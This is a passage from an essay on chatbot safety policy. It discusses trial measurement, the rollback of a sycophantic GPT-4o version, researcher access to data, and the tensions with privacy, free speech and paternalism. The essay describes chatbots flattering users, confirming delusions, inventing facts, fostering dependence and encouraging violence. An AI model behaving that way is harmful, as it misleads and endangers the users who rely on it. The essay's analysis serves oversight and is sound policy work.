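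The trial has to measure more than approval. OpenAI tested the sycophantic version of GPT-4o on a small group first, and the group liked it. A company could instead use trained raters or software to look for delusions that the model confirmed, abrupt decisions and signs of dependence, then contact a sample of consenting users weeks later to ask what they did. Even a good trial would miss harms that build up over a year. It could also miss a bank run, which might happen only when millions of people get the same wrong answer.

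Measurement therefore has to continue after the full release. A legal duty to measure would also reduce a company's incentive to remain ignorant, because ignorance would no longer protect it.

A company can withdraw a harmful version quickly only if it keeps the previous one ready and decides in advance what result would make it switch back. OpenAI needed about 24 hours to restore the earlier GPT-4o. A quick withdrawal also spares users some distress, since few people become attached to a version within three days. Withdrawing a model that people have relied on for a year is much more painful, and a company should plan for that separately. Voinea and colleagues add that if grave harms keep recurring despite serious efforts to prevent them, the most responsible choice may be to take the chatbot off the market.

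Outsiders need access to data because a company that finds a harm has commercial reasons to play it down. They could work on the company's own systems and take away only statistics, as long as they can choose their questions and publish the answers. The investigation of OpenAI's agents shows that such access is possible, but OpenAI set the terms, and an independent regulator could set fairer ones.

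### Privacy, free speech and paternalism

Monitoring conversations threatens users' privacy. People tell chatbots things they haven't told their doctors, and some would stop if they knew a stranger might read them. Automated ratings, like those Anthropic used to study Claude conversations, reduce this problem because researchers can work mainly with totals, but software still examines the conversations and someone has to check its accuracy.

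The threat is greater if a company has to identify individuals and report them to the police. OpenAI is resisting such a duty in lawsuits over a mass shooting in Canada, arguing that courts shouldn't hold it to the standard for psychotherapists, who have to warn the authorities about credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). Suppose that one user in a million is planning serious violence, and that software detects 90% of them but wrongly flags one in every 1,000 other users. Among 1.2 billion users, it would flag 1,080 people who are planning violence and about 1.2 million who aren't. Human reviewers could clear most of those wrongly flagged, but only by reading many private conversations. Measuring how often a model encourages violence doesn't require identifying users.

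Free speech is a stronger objection to rules about what chatbots may write than to rules about testing them. If a regulator could punish a company whenever its chatbot shifted political opinions, the company might refuse to discuss politics, and an unscrupulous government could call its critics' arguments manipulative. Character.AI's defence in the Garcia case also relied on users' right to receive information. Judge Conway allowed the company to assert that right on its users' behalf, according to the National Law Review. A duty to test new versions and keep an old one available doesn't restrict any particular opinion. But someone still has to decide which effects count as harm, which is much easier for a psychotic episode than for a changed opinion about strikes.

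Some adults also want a flattering companion and may resent a company that decides it is bad for them. Voinea and colleagues suggest removing first-person language and limiting memory, which could spoil the product for Ayrin and many others without making them safer. It would be less paternalistic to let people choose a warm or playful character while training every character not to confirm delusions or invent facts, since nobody can knowingly choose to believe something false. The case for overriding a user's preference is clearest when the chatbot is encouraging them to hurt someone else.
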